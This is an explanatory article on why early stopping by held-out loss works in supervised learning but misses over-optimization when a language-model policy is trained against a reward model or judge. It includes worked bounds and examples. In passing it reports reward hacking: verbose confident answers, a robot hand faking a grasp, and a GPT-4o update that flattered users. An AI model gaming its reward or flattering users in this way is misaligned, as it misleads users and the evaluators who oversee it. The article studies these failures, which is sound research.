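# Why early stopping on validation loss does not carry over to optimizing a proxy

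## How early stopping works in supervised learning

Early stopping is a method for deciding when to stop training a machine-learning model. During training, an engineer periodically measures the model's error on examples held out from training. That error usually falls at first and then rises, and the engineer keeps the version of the model with the lowest error.

Many systems now go through a different final stage of training, in which the engineer has no correct answers to compare with and instead optimizes the system for a higher score, such as a rating from another model, a rubric score, or the number of users who return. Such a score is an imperfect measure of what people want. The score on fresh tasks often doesn't fall even after the quality of the work has begun to decline, so waiting for it to fall is an unreliable way to decide when to stop. Early stopping depends on conditions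 that supervised learning satisfies almost automatically but that optimizing a score does not.

### Training, validation and test data

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that pair an input with a correct answer, called the label. For example, a photograph of an animal might be labeled with the animal's name. The loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. In classification, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps that lower the average loss on the training examples. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch.

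Training loss can fall because the model has learned a regularity that holds for new examples, or because it has fitted accidents of the particular sample, such as measurement noise. Engineers can't tell these apart from the training loss alone, so they divide their examples into three sets. They train on the training set, compare versions of the model on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new examples. The chosen version's validation loss is a slightly optimistic estimate, because the engineers picked that version for its low validation loss.

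As training continues, the training loss keeps falling, while the validation loss falls to a minimum and then rises. This rise indicates overfitting, which means the model's improvement on the training sample no longer extends to new data from the same source.

In 1989 Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, measured the effect on a deliberately difficult artificial task. They generated 64 points in 16 classes and added random noise to them twice, once for a training set and once for a test set. Their largest network had about ten times as many weights as there were numbers in the training data. In the less noisy version of the task, after 5,000 passes through the data, this network classified 47.2% of the training points and 40.5% of the test points correctly. After 10,000 passes, its training accuracy had nearly doubled to 91.1%, while its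 test accuracy had fallen by almost a third to 28.1%. Someone tracking only the training accuracy would have missed this decline.

The usual explanation for the shape of the validation loss curve is that two errors change in opposite directions. At the start, most of the network's error comes from approximating the pattern badly, and training reduces this error. But as the weights grow in size and variety, the network depends more on the particular sample it was trained on, and the error from this dependence grows. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a practical guide from the late 1990s, describes early stopping as detecting when the growing error begins to dominate.

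### The stopping rule

Prechelt starts from the textbook version of early stopping, which splits the data into a training set and a validation set, for instance in a 2-to-1 ratio. The procedure trains on the first set and checks the error on the second every few epochs. It stops as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check, and returns the weights from that previous check.

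Real validation curves are jagged, so the first rise in error is not a reliable signal to stop. Prechelt plots the curve for a small network trained to classify glass samples. The validation error passes through 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and it is lowest at epoch 205. There is already a good minimum at epoch 45. Compared with stopping shortly after that, training to epoch 400 takes about seven times as long and lowers the validation error by 1.1%. An engineer who has seen only the early part of the curve can't tell whether a better minimum will follow.

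The common remedy is a patience parameter, in the form that Khapra, in *Early stopping*, teaches it to university students. With a patience of k, the procedure runs as follows:

1. After every fixed number of training steps, compute the validation loss.
2. If it is the lowest so far, save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) and set a counter to zero.
3. If it is not, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches k, stop and return the saved checkpoint.

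A larger k takes more computation but reduces the risk of missing a later, lower minimum. The rule can still stop too soon in ordinary supervised learning. In double descent, for example, the validation error of some large networks falls, rises and then falls again.

The idea of stopping on held-out data is older than this recipe. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, cites Morgan and Bourlard for it. In their work on speech recognition, they trained networks to recognize the 50 phonemes of German from recordings of a single speaker. They checked performance on a second set of sentences after every pass and stopped when further training no longer improved it. Network size mattered much less when they stopped this way. A network with ten times as many weights as the best one did only 3.1 percentage points worse on the test sentences. They concluded that engineers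 should use an independent test set to decide how long to train, since no rule of thumb was available.

Prechelt systematically compared three families of stopping criteria. The first ends training when the validation error has risen a set percentage above its lowest value so far. The second divides that rise by a measure of how fast the training error is still falling, because a network that is still learning quickly may recover. The third ends training when the validation error has risen over several successive five-epoch stretches. This is close to patience, except that patience also counts checks at which the error falls without reaching a new low. He tested 14 criteria from these families on 12 real data sets and 12 network shapes, for a total of 1,296 training runs. The slowest criteria gave about 4% lower test error than the fastest but took about four times as long. Even the best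 criterion reached the lowest validation error found by any criterion in only about 80% of the runs. When it missed, the error was only slightly higher, since the minima along a validation curve tend to have similar values, so the exact form of the rule matters little in supervised learning.

How much early stopping helps depends on the amount of data. *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, by Amari, Murata and colleagues, shows that for very large samples, even stopping at the best possible moment gains almost nothing, about as much as removing half a parameter from the network. In their simulations of a network with 108 parameters, early stopping helped a great deal when there were fewer than roughly 30 training examples per parameter, where overfitting was certain. With more data, it did slight harm because the validation examples would have been more useful for training. The best share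 of examples to hold back for validation shrinks as the network grows, and is only about 7% for 100 parameters.

### Three conditions

Early stopping assumes that a rise in validation loss means the model is getting worse at what people want from it. This assumption holds only under three conditions.

1. **The validation labels record the quantity that one wants to predict.** In the speech data, the label is the phoneme that the speaker produced, and recognizing phonemes is the purpose of the network. A lower loss is therefore a better result, with nothing left to interpret. Had the people who labelled the recordings confused two phonemes in a consistent way, a network that reproduced their confusion would have got a lower validation loss for it.

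2. **The validation examples come from the distribution on which people will judge the model.** A distribution here is the source of the examples: which inputs turn up, how often, and with which labels. Prechelt notes that with representative data the validation error is an unbiased estimate of the network's actual performance. His experiments also contain a hint of what happens otherwise. The criteria based on a percentage rise did very badly on one of the 12 problems, which concerned buildings, and this problem included the only data set that he had split by date and not at random. He did not isolate the split as the cause, but it is a plausible one, because later records may differ from earlier ones.

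3. **That distribution stays fixed while the model changes.** A network that sorts photographs has no influence on the photographs. The validation set that was representative at the first checkpoint is just as representative at the hundredth, and a comparison between the two is fair. Spam filtering is a familiar exception. Senders rewrite their messages to get past the current filter, so last month's mail becomes a poorer sample of what the filter will face, and it does so because of the filter.

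Benchmark problems usually meet the third condition automatically, which may be why introductions to early stopping seldom mention it.

### What the method guarantees

When the conditions hold, a short calculation bounds how far early stopping can go wrong. Suppose training produces T checkpoints, the validation set has m independently drawn examples, and the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. A checkpoint's true loss is its average loss over the whole distribution. The validation loss is an estimate of the true loss, which nobody can observe directly.

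For a single checkpoint, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance of a bad estimate. The probability that the validation loss differs from the true loss by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

The engineer looks at T checkpoints and picks the one that seems best, so all T estimates have to be good at once. The chance that at least one of them is bad is no greater than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is $2Te^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small tolerated probability of failure $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

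$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all T validation losses are within $\epsilon$ of their true losses. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove this result for any finite set of models.

Suppose the validation loss of every checkpoint is within $\epsilon$ of its true loss, and the engineer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The true loss of the chosen checkpoint is at most $\epsilon$ above its validation loss, which is no higher than the validation loss of the best checkpoint, the one with the lowest true loss. The best checkpoint's validation loss is at most $\epsilon$ above its true loss, so the chosen checkpoint's true loss is at most $2\epsilon$ above the best checkpoint's.

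With 100 checkpoints, 10,000 validation examples and a 5% chance of failure, $2T/\delta$ is 4,000 and $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(4{,}000)/20{,}000} \approx 0.02$. If the loss is the error rate, the engineer can be 95% confident that every measured error rate is within about two percentage points of the true one, and that the chosen checkpoint is within about four points of the best. When patience ends the run early, the bound covers only the checkpoints evaluated by then, not a better one that training would have reached later.

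$\epsilon$ depends on the number of checkpoints only through a logarithm. With 10,000 checkpoints instead of 100, it rises from 0.020 to 0.025, so an engineer can check the validation loss hundreds of times in a run and still rely on it. However, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David warn that trying too many models for the size of the validation set leads to overfitting to that set.

Their proof also requires that the validation set be independent of the models being compared. Plain early stopping meets this requirement because the validation loss determines when training stops but doesn't affect the weights of any checkpoint. In their speech work, Morgan and Bourlard also reduced the size of the training steps when accuracy on the test sentences fell, so the test sentences did affect the weights. To check whether this mattered, they set aside a third set of examples that played no part in training,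 and found no significant difference in accuracy between it and the test sentences.

The only error in the calculation is sampling error, the gap between the average over m examples and the average over the entire distribution. More data shrinks this gap. Using four times as many validation examples halves $\epsilon$, and using a million instead of 10,000 reduces it to 0.002. An engineer who doubts a validation curve can collect more examples from the same source and recompute it.

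### Optimizing a proxy

For much of what people want from a language model, no set of correct labels exists. Someone who asks for an explanation of a contract, for example, wants a correct and useful answer. That is the true objective, but nobody can measure it directly for millions of answers. Engineers therefore optimize a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. A common proxy is the output of a reward model, a second neural network that engineers train on human judgements, typically about which of two answers a person preferred, to score new answers. Other proxies are a verdict from a language model judge or the share of automatic tests that a program passes. The model or system whose outputs engineers are trying to improve is called the policy.

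Two methods of raising the proxy score are widely used. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats, often thousands of times. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 there is no optimization, and a larger n optimizes the proxy more strongly. In both methods, the natural counterpart of the validation loss is the average proxy score on prompts held out of the optimization. Engineers would like a fall in that score to warn them of over-optimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

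## Overfitting and over-optimization are different failures

Suppose an engineer optimizes a policy against a reward model and tracks three averages: the reward model's score on the training prompts, its score on held-out prompts, and experts' grades for the answers. All three start at 6 out of 10. In a run that overfits, the score on the training prompts climbs to 8 while the score on the held-out prompts stays at 6, because the policy has improved only on the prompts used in training. In a run that over-optimizes, the reward model's score climbs to 8 on both sets of prompts while the experts' average grade drops to 5.

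The training proxy is the proxy whose score the optimizer is raising. For each checkpoint, let $P$ be the training proxy's average score over the whole distribution of prompts, $\hat{P}$ its average over the training prompts alone, and $V$ the average score on the true objective. A policy overfits when further optimization raises $\hat{P}$ but not $P$. It over-optimizes when further optimization raises $P$ and lowers $V$.

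The training average and the held-out average both estimate $P$, and overfitting makes them diverge. In over-optimization, $P$ itself diverges from $V$. Comparing the two averages can reveal overfitting but not over-optimization, because neither average measures $V$. Both failures can occur in the same run.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's introductory book on training language models against reward models, makes the same distinction. In overfitting, training accuracy improves while held-out accuracy degrades, but both measure the same task on different data. In over-optimization, the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy diverges from what users want. His examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare words that a reward model scores too highly. In a lecture on the same material, *Over-Optimization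 and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, he adds that the proxy score also improves on the validation set, and he calls this a problem of measurement rather than generalization.

The lecture describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because it agreed with almost anything users told it. By Lambert's account, the training had included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal had outweighed the others. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in A/B tests. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery. The A/B test users' approval was close to what the training had rewarded, and they gave it in new conversations, so memorized training examples can't explain it.

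### Goodhart's law

Over-optimization is an instance of Goodhart's law. In writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Lambert traces the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Hoskin in 1996.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. For a classifier trained on 1,000 photographs, accuracy on those photographs is a proxy for accuracy on all photographs.

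Overfitting and over-optimization have different causes, though they look alike. In both, the number being optimized keeps improving while the thing people want improves and then declines. Early stopping works dependably for a classifier, so it's natural to try it on a policy too. But a classifier's accuracy on its 1,000 training photographs is a flawed proxy only because it covers no other photographs, and testing on new ones fixes that. A reward model that overrates long answers overrates them on new prompts as well.

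Training against a reward model relies on a chain of proxies. The score on the training prompts is a proxy for the score on all prompts. That score is a proxy for the judgements of the people who compared answers to produce the reward model's training data, and those judgements are a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between judgements and wants as a separate source of over-optimization, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. Held-out prompts test only whether the score on the training prompts matches the score on all prompts.

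The word "overfitting" causes further confusion because the reward model is also a trained network and can overfit the comparisons in its training data. It then gives high scores to features that raters happened to prefer in that sample. A policy optimized against it will learn to produce those features on every prompt, including held-out ones. This failure in the policy is over-optimization, even though it results from overfitting in the reward model.

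An imperfect proxy doesn't have to cause a decline. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals the true quality $X$ plus noise $Z$ that is independent of it. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $s$ is

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. Quality rises less than the score, but it keeps rising. This is regressional Goodhart, one of four kinds in a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Causal Goodhart is similar. For example, longer answers may score well because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer adds nothing to its quality.

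Gao and colleagues did observe a decline, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the answers beyond the range of the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. The remaining kind is adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and advised caution in extrapolating to stronger ones.

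### Four meanings of "held-out"

Supervised validation works when the labels record the right quantity, the examples are representative, and their distribution stays fixed during training. People use "held-out" for at least four measurements of a policy, which meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Held-out measurement | What it holds constant | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same proxy | The scorer, with all its systematic errors | Representative examples and a fixed distribution, but only for the prompts |
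| Fresh scores from the same noisy judge | The judge, its systematic errors and usually the answers | None of the three conditions; it removes luck from individual verdicts |
| A second proxy trained on other data | Often the kind of rater, the instructions and the type of model | The right quantity, in part: errors peculiar to the training proxy drop out |
| A measurement of the true objective | The answers | The right quantity, and with representative prompts the other two conditions |

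Held-out prompts are the closest equivalent to a validation set, but only the prompts stay fixed. The reward model scores answers, which change with each checkpoint, so it may be accurate on the early answers and inaccurate on the later ones.

Scoring the chosen answers again matters when the judge is inconsistent. A language model judge may give the same answer a 7 once and an 8 the next time. An engineer who scores 100 answers once each and picks the best will tend to pick answers that scored high by luck, so a second round of scoring will give the winners lower scores on average. Averaging many scores for each answer removes the luck, but the judge's average score can still be wrong.

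Scoring a policy with a second proxy can expose quirks that the first reward model learned from its own training data, which new prompts scored by the first model can't. Lambert describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of the models. Late in training, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. But if the raters behind both halves overrated confident answers, both models will too. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may correlate substantially with one another.

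To measure the true objective, lawyers might check whether an explanation of a contract is correct. This measurement stays valid as the answers change, because lawyers can judge whatever the policy produces, but it is expensive. With 10 checkpoints, 200 graded answers for each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for early stopping gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(400)/400} \approx 0.12$. The measured share of correct answers could therefore be off by 12 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate decline.

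### When both splits contain the same shortcut

A held-out score can also miss a failure in supervised learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated shape, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

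Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on new data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically. An overfitted rule fails even on new data from the same source. A network can solve the star-and-moon task using at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on pictures from the same source can show which rule the network uses. More data doesn't help either, and Geirhos and colleagues note that very large data sets still contain many shortcuts.

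*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Training followed the standard stopping rule and ended after three epochs without an improvement in validation loss. Pneumonia was reported in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH. A network could also identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Recognizing the hospital system was therefore a good way to predict the label.

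The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the two-hospital test.

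To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group, and the groups differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates at both, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Of the five networks, the one that scored highest on new X-rays from the two hospitals scored lowest in Indiana.

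The five networks were trained separately and were not checkpoints of one run, so they don't show performance declining during training. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 is within the margin of error, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far outside it. Zech and colleagues distinguish this gap from overfitting, since every score came from X-rays the networks had not seen.

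They also describe a shortcut that testing at a new hospital might not reveal. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube and miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network could score well on outside data too. Similarly, a second proxy fails to expose an error that is also in its own training data.

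Selecting on validation performance can even favour the shortcut. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) points out that if some setting of a correction method leaves the shortcut in place, that setting will probably have the highest validation accuracy, so engineers will select it. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes the same effect in systems that learn to control a robot or a car by copying experts. The shortcut lowers both training and validation loss on the experts' recordings, but the system fails badly when it takes control.

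Researchers studying shortcuts therefore look for other stopping criteria. One is accuracy on the group of validation examples where the model does worst, which normally requires group labels. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), several existing methods did substantially worse on celebrity photographs when early stopping could not use group labels, and many did worse than ordinary training. With group labels, small samples become a problem again. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that even the corrected measure was unreliable when validation sets had very few minority examples.

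*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) takes another approach, altering validation images until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether each alteration is a legitimate reason for a different answer, and the share of alterations the teacher accepts replaces validation accuracy as the guide. The teacher's judgments add information that the validation labels lack.

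### When validation labels are wrong at random

A validation set can be full of wrong labels and still pick a good checkpoint. Suppose there are $c$ classes, and each label has a probability $\eta$ of being wrong, with all wrong classes equally likely. If a classifier's true error rate is $R$, its error rate against the noisy labels has two parts. When the classifier is right, it disagrees with the label with probability $\eta$. When it is wrong, it agrees with the label only if the label happens to be wrong in the same way, which has probability $\eta/(c-1)$. Adding the two parts gives

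$$R_{\text{noisy}} = (1-R)\,\eta + R\left(1-\frac{\eta}{c-1}\right) = \eta + R\left(1-\frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right).$$

Toner and Storkey (2024) state this relation in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* and check it on handwritten digits with 36% wrong labels. With ten classes and this share of wrong labels, the factor in front of $R$ is 0.6, so checkpoints with true error rates of 10% and 20% have measured error rates of 42% and 48%. Both measured rates are far too high, but the better checkpoint still has the lower one. With ten classes, the order stays the same as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

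The noise does shrink the difference between the two checkpoints, from 10 points to 6, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many examples. A small validation set can fail for this reason, and more data would fix the problem. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) found that early stopping with 6,000 validation images gave accuracy about 2 to 7 points lower than a criterion that needs no validation set. The paper suggests this is because small validation sets give highly variable estimates, especially with noisy labels.

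Label noise is often uneven, with some pairs of classes confused more often than others. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a weaker guarantee for noise that depends only on the true class. If the correct label is more common than any particular wrong label within every class, a perfect classifier has the highest possible accuracy against the noisy labels. This is because the best guess at a noisy label is the most common label for that class, which is the correct one. But uneven noise can still make the less accurate of two imperfect checkpoints score higher.

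Toner and Storkey used noisy validation accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. In their data, 42% of the labels had switched to one particular wrong class. The chosen tree was 18% less accurate than the best one. For a neural network on the same data, however, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same time.

Across ten data sets and six loss functions, using noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training neural networks worked as well as using clean ones in 93% of settings. The criterion was lenient, since it counted overlapping uncertainty ranges as a match and each setting had only three runs. In one setting, the ranges overlapped even though the average accuracies were 54% and 75%. Most differences were small, though. Toner and Storkey admit their theory doesn't explain why the method works so well.

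The method stops working once the most common label for a class is wrong, for example because people label most wolves as dogs. A classifier that repeats the mistake then gets a better validation score than a correct one, as with phonemes that labellers consistently confuse. In Toner and Storkey's experiments, early stopping on noisy labels gave the same results as early stopping on clean labels until the noise reached this point, when the results immediately diverged.

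The hospital X-rays and the mislabelled wolves both come from ordinary supervised learning, and a validation set can't reveal either problem, just as held-out prompts can't reveal a reward model's bias toward long answers. Conversely, a judge that makes only random mistakes can be a usable guide even in reinforcement learning. Whether held-out data can reveal a decline depends on whether the error is systematic and whether the held-out measurement repeats it. Shared bias is the part of the training proxy's error that a held-out proxy score repeats, and idiosyncratic error is the rest.

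## Why a shared bias does not show in the held-out score

An engineer who compares the training proxy with a held-out proxy can see only the errors on which they differ. A bias they share raises both scores by the same amount, so the comparison does not reveal it.

As before, $P$ is the training proxy's average score over the whole distribution of prompts, and $V$ is the policy's average on the true objective. Let $H$ be the held-out proxy's average score for the same policy. The training proxy overstates the policy's quality by $P - V$, and this overstatement has two parts:

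$$P - V = (P - H) + (H - V).$$

The equation holds for any $H$, because $H$ cancels. Engineers can collect both proxy scores, so they can measure $P - H$, the visible gap. They can't measure $H - V$, the hidden error, because it contains the true objective.

Suppose the training proxy is $P = V + B + I$, where $V$ is the true value, $B$ is a shared bias, and $I$ is an idiosyncratic error. The held-out proxy has only the shared bias, so $H = V + B$. The visible gap, $P - H$, is therefore $I$, and it stays the same however large the hidden error $B$ becomes.

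If the held-out score comes from new prompts and the same reward model, $H$ and $P$ share the whole error. The visible gap between them is therefore zero at every checkpoint, apart from sampling error.

A second proxy usually has its own errors. If these add $J$ to its score, the visible gap becomes $I - J$ and the hidden error becomes $B + J$. Errors in the second proxy, rather than in the training proxy, can therefore cause a gap.

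The two scores also need a common scale. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers, so only differences between its scores are meaningful, and adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) suggests reporting how much the overstatement has changed since the start, which separates an initial offset from the effect of optimization.

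### More prompts and more judges

For a held-out score measured on a finite number of prompts, the Hoeffding bound limits the likely distance from $H$, not from $V$.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the training proxy overstates quality by 0.10, and the held-out proxy shares 0.08 of that error. The true gap between the two proxies' scores is then 0.02. Sampling error could easily hide this gap with 1,000 prompts. A million prompts would let the engineer measure it to within about 0.003, but would still give no estimate of the shared 0.08.

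Adding judges has a similar limit. If each judge's error is the shared bias plus an independent error, averaging many judges cancels the independent errors but leaves the shared bias. Disagreement between the judges reveals only their independent errors, because subtracting one judge's score from another's removes whatever they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states this result for groups of judges in general. In experiments with groups of reward models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models had similar error patterns.

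Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much language model judges' errors overlap. Ten judges each chose the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs for which the researchers had trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much statistical information as

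$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, which here is 3.5. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, so even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

The errors of more accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which averaged 92% accuracy. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All these figures come from a fixed set of answers, so they don't show what happens when a policy optimizes against the judges. Computing them also required the trusted labels, since votes alone don't show whether judges agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake.

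### A worked example

A held-out proxy that shares only part of the error will eventually show a decline, but it may do so too late. The following example uses invented numbers.

Let $t$ be the optimization effort. All scores are 0 for the starting policy, and

$$V(t) = 10t - t^2, \qquad P(t) = 10t.$$

True quality peaks at 25 when $t = 5$ and falls back to 0 by $t = 10$, while the training proxy rises throughout. The proxy's error is $t^2$, which is negligible at first but later dominates.

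The held-out proxy repeats a share $s$ of this error, so

$$H(t) = 10t - t^2 + s\,t^2 = 10t - (1-s)\,t^2.$$

Its slope is $10 - 2(1-s)t$, which reaches zero at $t = 5/(1-s)$. An engineer who follows the early stopping rule with no sampling error will choose the checkpoint at that $t$.

| Share of the error repeated, $s$ | Stopping point, $t$ | Held-out score there | True quality there |
|---|---|---|---|
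| 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 31.3 | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 125 | −375 |
| 1 | never | keeps rising | keeps falling |

Substituting the stopping point into $V$ and dividing by the peak of 25 gives the share of the possible gain that the engineer keeps:

$$\frac{V\!\left(\frac{5}{1-s}\right)}{25} = \frac{1-2s}{(1-s)^2} = 1 - \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^2.$$

When the bias is only partly shared, the held-out score does peak, but too late. With $s = 0.5$, it peaks at $t = 10$, twice the amount of optimization that maximizes true quality. Between $t = 5$ and $t = 10$, the held-out score rises from 37.5 to 50 while true quality falls from 25 to 0, so early stopping would not trigger during the decline.

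The delay can erase the whole gain from optimization. The squared term in the formula is the fraction of the gain that is lost. At $s = 0.2$ it is only about 6%, because true quality is nearly flat around its peak and overshooting slightly does little harm. At $s = 0.5$ it is 100%, so the chosen policy is no better than the one before optimization, and with any larger share it is worse. A held-out proxy's usefulness for stopping therefore depends on how much of the error it repeats, and a proxy that removes half of the error can still be useless.

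A held-out proxy that is too strict does much less damage. Suppose the training proxy overrates long answers and the held-out proxy penalizes them more than they deserve, so $s$ is negative. With $s = -1$, the held-out score peaks at $t = 2.5$, so the engineer stops at half the right effort. True quality there is 18.75, which is still 75% of the possible gain.

### How far the quadratic drives the numbers

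Part of the result holds for any smooth curves, not just the quadratic. True quality starts to fall when the training proxy's error grows faster than its score. The held-out score repeats a share $s$ of that error, so it starts to fall only when the remaining share, $1-s$, grows faster than the training proxy's score. The error must therefore grow $1/(1-s)$ times as fast as the training proxy's score before the held-out score starts to fall. That is twice as fast for $s = 0.5$ and five times as fast for $s = 0.8$.

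The error's growth rate affects how soon the held-out proxy signals a stop after true quality begins to fall, and how much quality the policy loses meanwhile. If the error grows as $t^3$ instead of $t^2$, a held-out proxy that repeats half of it preserves 71% of the gain, because the error accelerates quickly and the signal comes soon after quality begins to fall. If the error grows as $t^{1.5}$, repeating a third of it is enough to lose the entire gain. For an error that grows as $t^p$, the gain disappears when the held-out proxy repeats a fraction $s = 1 - 1/p$ of it.

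The quadratic has some experimental support. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model to play the part of the true objective and optimized policies against smaller reward models trained on its choices. They measured optimization effort by a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

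$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, this is the true quality in the worked example. They proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

The evidence for modeling the training proxy's score as a straight line is weaker. Gao and colleagues describe the proxy scores as eventually growing roughly linearly in $d$, but a linear fit did not work well.

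For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which falls more gradually after its peak, so the held-out score turns down later. Suppose, as in the worked example, that the training proxy's score is a straight line and twice the gold score at the turnover. If the held-out proxy repeats a share $s$ of the error, setting the slope of its score to zero puts the stopping point at $e^x$ times the right distance, where $x = 2s/(1-s)$. The share of the gain kept is $e^x(1-x)$. A held-out proxy that repeats 20% of the error keeps 82% of the gain instead of 94%, and the gain disappears at $s = 1/3$ instead of $1/2$.

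The −375 in the table is not a realistic prediction, because many real scores have a lower limit and most runs would end before $t = 25$ for lack of time or money. The share $s$ is also unlikely to stay constant during a run, and if it grows, the signal comes even later.

True quality doesn't always rise before it falls. Wahi constructs a case with five possible answers in which the most common one is worthless, but the proxy scores it 0.90 out of 1. Best-of-n sampling then lowers true quality from the start, as the policy gives the worthless answer more and more often. The right amount of optimization in this case is none, so a stopping rule that assumes true quality will peak during training doesn't work.

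### Constant bias is harmless

Every judge has some bias, but a constant bias doesn't affect the stopping point. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, its curve is one point too high everywhere and still peaks at the same checkpoint. Wahi shows this for best-of-n sampling. A proxy that equals the true score plus a constant ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one can't systematically lower true quality.

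Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same fact to interpret an experiment in *Rubric Dropout*. They optimized policies against a language model judge and had a stronger judge score the same answers. The stronger judge's score eventually fell while the training judge's score kept rising. A fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it can't explain why the curves move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap between the two scores and look only at how it changes. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could still change along with the policy, which this reasoning doesn't rule out.

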